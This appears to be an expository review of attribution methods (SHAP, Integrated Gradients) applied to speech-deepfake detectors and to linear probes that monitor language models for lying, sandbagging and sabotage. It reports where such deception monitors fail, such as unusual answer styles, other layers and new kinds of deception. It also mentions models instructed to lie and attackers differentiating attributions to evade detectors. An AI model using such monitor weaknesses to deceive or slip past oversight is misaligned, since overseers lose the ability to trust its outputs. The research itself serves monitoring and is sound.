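Staněk and colleagues measured how much hidden activations contributed to the scores of three speech detectors. All three start with WavLM, a large network pretrained on speech, which produces a set of activations for every 20 milliseconds of sound. A smaller classifier (AASIST, CA-MHFA or SLS) turns these into a score, and a high score means "spoofed". The detectors' equal error rates on ASVspoof 5 were 4.06%, 5.26% and 3.98%.

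The researchers cut each network just before the smaller classifier and applied Integrated Gradients to the classifier. For the baseline, they averaged the activations over every frame of every genuine training recording and repeated this average for the length of the explained recording. They rejected a baseline of zeros because the classifier would never have processed anything like it. Their baseline is also unnatural, since no real recording produces the same activations at every moment. It may also enlarge the shares of silent frames, because most frames contain speech and silence probably differs more from the average. But all three detectors had this kind of baseline, and silence did not receive large shares in every one.

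The researchers then added up the shares of all units in all layers for each frame. The version of WavLM they used has 13 layers of 768 units, so each total combines nearly 10,000 shares. The totals show when the evidence occurs but not which units contributed to it, and positive and negative shares can cancel within a frame. The timing is also approximate. WavLM combines information from the whole recording in every frame, so a frame's activations may reflect a sound from elsewhere in the recording.

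Three researchers with experience of fake speech listened to 100 recordings and labelled the sounds at the highest peaks. All the detectors had classified 60 of these correctly with high confidence. Another 20 were confident errors, and 20 had scores near the threshold. AASIST's peaks were often in silence or at abrupt changes in background noise. CA-MHFA's were in single speech sounds such as "s", and SLS's were at word boundaries or where frequencies were missing. Staněk and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed.

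Combining the three detectors' scores should reduce errors if the detectors rely on different cues, but it lowered the EER only slightly, to 3.77%. The researchers suggest the gain was small because all three detectors fail on heavily compressed audio.

### What masking changed

Staněk and colleagues then tested the annotators' findings by altering the whole evaluation set. The table gives each detector's EER and its false acceptances at the original threshold, both as percentages.

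| Change | AASIST: EER | AASIST: false acceptances | CA-MHFA: EER | CA-MHFA: false acceptances | SLS: EER | SLS: false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06 | 4.06 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Silence masked | 5.08 | 99.99 | 5.32 | 5.50 | 4.54 | 47.01 |
| Loud speech masked | 17.81 | 22.41 | 5.17 | 5.12 | 4.03 | 5.64 |
| Loudness evened out | 6.78 | 4.61 | 7.67 | 3.86 | 7.32 | 4.18 |

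Silence was masked by replacing 90% of each non-speech frame's activations with the average for genuine silence. AASIST then accepted almost every fake, but its EER rose by only about one percentage point. The replacement moved nearly all scores towards "bona fide", including those of genuine recordings, so false rejections fell from 4.06% to 0.01%. The EER barely changed because it depends only on the order of the scores, which the shift mostly preserved.

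The test therefore shows that AASIST's score depends heavily on the activations in non-speech frames. It does not show that AASIST needs silence to distinguish fakes from genuine speech, since it could still rank the recordings almost as well after the masking. The speech alone may contain enough evidence. Some information about the silence also survived in the remaining 10%, and WavLM may have mixed some into the speech frames.

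As well as removing information, the replacement inserted activations typical of genuine recordings. Li and Janson distinguish this kind of false information from a loss of information. A second test could use the average for spoofed silence instead. If the scores then jumped towards "spoofed" by a similar amount, most of the shift would come from the inserted activations.

The results for loud speech contradict the annotations. Replacing the loudest speech frames with an average of their neighbours hardly affected CA-MHFA, the detector whose peaks were in speech sounds, but greatly worsened AASIST's ranking. The researchers suggest that AASIST treated the smoothing as a sign of forgery. That would mainly increase false rejections, which did rise from 4.06% to 8.73%, but false acceptances rose much more, so AASIST probably also uses information in loud speech that the annotators' labels missed.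 The test may have missed the relevant cue for CA-MHFA, because sounds such as "s" are usually quieter than vowels.

Evening out the loudness, which imitates an effect of heavy compression, gave the clearest result. It raised false rejections to between 8.4% and 11.9% in all three detectors, which agrees with the annotators' finding that many confident errors were on compressed recordings. Because the researchers changed the sound itself rather than the hidden activations, the result does not depend on a choice of replacement activations.

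### Shares as input to a second network

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) used hidden-unit shares to detect adversarial examples rather than to explain predictions. Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Fidel and colleagues suspected that such an image would produce an unusual pattern of shares even if it looked normal. They used Deep SHAP to compute each last-hidden-layer unit's share for each class. For a classifier of small colour photographs, 64 units and ten classes gave 640 shares per image. They then trained a second network to recognise adversarial images from these shares.

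The second network had an AUROC of 0.966 on photographs and 0.967 on handwritten digits. On kinds of attack left out of its training data, the figures were 0.965 and 0.973. Each kind was an algorithm paired with a measure of the change's size, so the training data could still include the same algorithm with a different measure.

This early study showed that hidden-unit shares can be useful inputs, but it gives no evidence that they are faithful explanations. With a fixed background set, the 640 shares depend only on the 64 activations, so they add no information to them. Multiplying each activation by an arbitrary non-zero number would also preserve the information, but the products would explain nothing. Training the second network on the activations themselves would show whether the Shapley calculation helped. Fidel and colleagues instead compared their results with published figures for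 other methods.

They left attacks designed to fool both networks for future work, citing research in which attackers bypassed ten earlier detection methods. They expected such attacks to be difficult because SHAP values are not differentiable, which would prevent an attacker from following a gradient. But when the shares divide a logit among the units of the last hidden layer, each share is a weight times a difference, which an attacker's program can easily differentiate.

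### What a probe's shares explain

The same simple formula applies to linear probes. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's hidden activations:

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

If the units are independent, or the analyst uses the interventional expectation, each unit's Shapley value is its weight times the distance of its activation from the average *μ*ᵢ:

*φ*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)

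In a linear probe, a unit with a weight of 0.5, an activation of 3 and an average activation of 1 gets a Shapley value of 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer if its baseline is the average activation. Agreement between the two methods on a linear probe therefore only confirms that the software works.

The formula needs small adjustments for some probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports that probes effectively detect sabotage and unverbalised deception, trains a separate linear probe at each of six layers. It divides the activations by a fixed number for each layer, so an analyst would divide the shares by the same number. The formula does not hold for the paper's small non-linear probes, which have 256 hidden units, and the usual estimators can give different results for them.

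For a speech detector's last hidden layer, the formula explains the detector's verdict, because the weights are part of the computation that produces it. A probe's weights are trained separately, and the language model runs the same way without them. Suppose two units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, both become active when a model lies, but the model's later layers use only *h*₁. A probe that puts all its weight on *h*₂ can still detect the lies. Its shares then give *h*₂ all the credit, although changing *h*₂ would change the probe's score but not the model's answer.

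Such shares correctly explain why the probe raised an alarm. That may be all an operator needs when checking a false alarm. To learn how the model produced the lie, a researcher has to change the activations and observe what the model does.

### Testing the model underneath

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran such a test on Gemma 2 9B. The prompts told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly. The researchers took an existing probe for truth and expressed it in terms of the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder. If feature *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and direction *d*ᵢ, the weighted sum in the probe is approximately

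*w* · *h* ≈ Σ *a*ᵢ(*w* · *d*ᵢ)

The probe therefore gives feature *i* an effective weight of *w* · *d*ᵢ. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of this weight, and then by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would produce fewer than one.

They then removed features and counted how often the model's answer switched. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists switched 13% of the answers, and removing 54 switched 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe switched 6%, and removing random features switched 1%. But the probe-only features had almost five times as much effect on the probe's score as the shared ones.

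The gap was smaller in a stricter test, which ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing shared features switched 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. The probe's weights are therefore a weak guide to the model's behaviour, but better than chance.

Removing shared features also did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False". The removal took away evidence for "True" whether or not the statement was true.

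An effective weight also doesn't account for how active a feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by both weight and activation, removing those features switched 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the features with the largest weights. A feature's Shapley value combines the two similarly, as (*w* · *d*ᵢ) times the activation minus its average, so it might predict the model's behaviour better than the weights do. The researchers did not test this.

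#### Shapley values of autoencoder features

Samuel Xie and Noura Al-Moubayed tested Shapley values in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for its seventh layer. They trained a linear and a non-linear probe to judge from these features whether a film review was positive, and both were right about three quarters of the time. To measure a feature's real effect, they altered its activation and recorded how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

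For the non-linear probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method ranked the features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. The three methods agreed much less with the measured effects, especially with the direction of those effects.

The result for direction partly reflects Xie and Al-Moubayed's choice to average each feature's signed shares over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its average activation in those sentences and in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is largely random. The probe's plain weights do not have this problem, and their correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.41. The three attribution methods also used the same 100 background sentences, so shared sampling error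 may account for some of their agreement.

Shares for single sentences avoid this averaging. For the linear probe, these shares had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effects among the features active in a sentence, compared with −0.31 for the averaged shares. Single-sentence shares did better in 88% of the sentences, but their correlation would still be a poor basis for predicting what a particular feature does.

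Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited, so they knew what had changed. They either added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only emotional word. A good attribution should rank the features whose activations changed above the others. SHAP's AUROC was 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions.

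The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to notice. The design may also have made deletions harder to notice, because the added clause came at the end of the sentence, next to where the researchers recorded the activations, while a deleted word could be anywhere. A feature that a deletion switches off also gets a small share in the edited sentence, because most features are inactive in most background sentences too.

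The success with additions is less impressive because shares averaged over 2,000 other sentences had the same AUROC of 0.792. Explaining the individual sentence therefore did not improve the AUROC, and SHAP may simply have identified features generally associated with emotional words.

These results come from one small model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task, with sentiment measured narrowly by the effect on two words. They show that agreement among methods is poor evidence of faithfulness inside a network, but they do not establish how SHAP would perform on a larger model or a purpose-built detector.

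### Attention heads and wrong answers

There are far fewer attention heads than autoencoder features, and several studies have used attention heads to predict a language model's mistakes. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) clustered the attention patterns of each head in StarCoder2, a family of code-completion models. They then used a set of decision trees to predict from each head's cluster whether a completion was correct. The trees were right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing.

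SHAP divided the trees' predictions among up to 1,920 heads. These shares explain the trees, but Katzy and colleagues also tested them on the code model. For each task, they took 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong completions, set selected heads to zero and ran the model again. Removing a few heads with extreme shares often helped. The best result was a net gain of 271 correct completions, or 13.6% of the sample, when the largest model predicted the end of a line. Removing too many of these heads made every completion wrong. In the smallest model, this took 100 to 400 heads, depending on the task and the sign of the shares. Removing random heads, or heads with shares near zero, caused only a gradual decline.

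The size of a head's share therefore indicated how much the code model depended on that head, but the sign did not reliably indicate whether removing the head would help or harm. Heads with positive shares were associated with correct completions, so removing them should have done harm. However, removing a few of them could help as much as removing heads with negative shares.

The reported gain also depends on the sample, where half the completions were wrong. Suppose a change corrects 30% of the wrong completions but makes 5% of the correct ones wrong. It raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points in such a sample, but lowers it by 1.5 points for a model that is right 90% of the time.

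*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* uses a simpler statistic, the spread of each head's attention:

spread = 1 − Σ *p*ⱼ²

Here *p*ⱼ is the fraction of the head's attention that goes to position *j*. The spread is 0 if all the attention goes to one position and 0.75 if it is divided equally among four. Wide spread tends to accompany wrong answers. The average spread over all heads, which requires no training, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets. A logistic regression that learned a separate weight for each head reached 0.867 on the kind of question it was trained on. On other datasets, it did no better than the untrained average, and the two AUROCs differed by only 0.001.

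SHAP values for this regression were largest in the middle layers, on average about a third to just over half of the way through the network. But if the learned weights have no advantage on new questions, a ranking of heads based on them probably reflects the training dataset as much as the language model.

*Latent Debate* (2025) applies SHAP to decision trees that detect false statements by a language model. The trees' inputs summarise signals from the model's lower, middle and upper layers. Disagreement among the middle-layer signals had the most influence on the trees' predictions. As in similar studies, the SHAP values explain the predictions of a separate classifier rather than the language model's answer.

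### Deception probes outside their training data

A probe's shares are only as informative about deception as the probe itself. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained linear probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Some prompts told the model to answer factual questions honestly and others told it to lie. On new examples of the same kind, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

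In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes Kumar checked recognised these failed lies as well as the successful ones. They apparently detected the instruction to deceive, or perhaps the model's intention to do so. The probes' Shapley shares could explain why a model appeared to be following such an instruction, but they would not be evidence that its answer was false.

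Kumar then asked the models to answer in unusual styles, such as slang or Shakespearean English. The table gives the average AUROC for the largest model on the same four styles, none of which were in the probes' training data.

| Training data | Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers | 34 | 0.921 |
| Plain answers and four other styles | 34 | 0.983 |

The added styles helped, but most of the recovery came with the change of layer. Kumar nevertheless concludes that the failures come from narrow training data and that adding styles repairs them. Both probes trained on plain answers were nearly perfect on plain answers, so a developer who tested them only on such answers would have had little reason to prefer one over the other. The choice of layer for a probe can therefore matter more than any detail of the method used to explain it.

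Probes also failed on different kinds of deception. The largest model's probe for instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on a dataset in which the model's answers contradicted its own estimated beliefs. This is far below 0.5, so the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Even perfectly faithful shares of these scores would present evidence of deception in honest answers.

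#### Important to the probe, useless elsewhere

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied which parts of a probe transfer to new kinds of deception. They trained a probe on role-play by Llama 3.1 8B. They used the activations' principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, instead of the original units. The probe's Shapley shares for these components would therefore differ from its shares for the units, as they do after any rotation of a layer.

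They ranked the components by the absolute value of their probe weight times their standard deviation. This is close to ranking them by average absolute SHAP value, which is about 0.8 times that product for a normally distributed component.

The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on a dataset about reporting insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Training the probe on only the highest-ranked components gave about the same results. Probes trained on the same role-play but with other sets of around 15 components reached 0.929 and 0.832. Yoo and Skapars found these sets using labelled examples from the new datasets, so a developer without those labels could not expect to match these scores.

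A SHAP ranking would thus have correctly identified the components the probe depended on, but those components transferred poorly, so a probe built from the ones with the largest shares would also have transferred poorly. When Yoo and Skapars instead had another language model read examples for each component and judge which components represented a general contrast between honesty and deception, the AUROC rose to 0.881 for insider trading but only to 0.662 for sandbagging. They studied one layer of one model and did not remove components to test whether the model used them.

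One probe's shares may also differ completely from another's. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise arguments that language models had written for wrong answers. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. The number of usable directions ranged from about 20 in a model with 3 billion parameters to nearly 100 in two larger ones. Later probes were less accurate, but they still detected deception without the earlier directions. The units with the largest shares in one probe are therefore not necessarily the only units in the model that can be used to detect deception.

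Boxo and colleagues also traced a probe's score back to the words of an argument. They used gradients rather than Shapley values and showed only one example.

No published study appears to have used Shapley values to divide a deception probe's score among hidden units and then tested the shares on the language model. The calculation would take seconds for a linear probe, since the formula needs only the weights, the activations and the average activations. The test would take more work because researchers would have to change the units with the largest shares, compare the effect on the model's answers with the effect of changing the same number of random units, and repeat this for lies that no prompt had requested.
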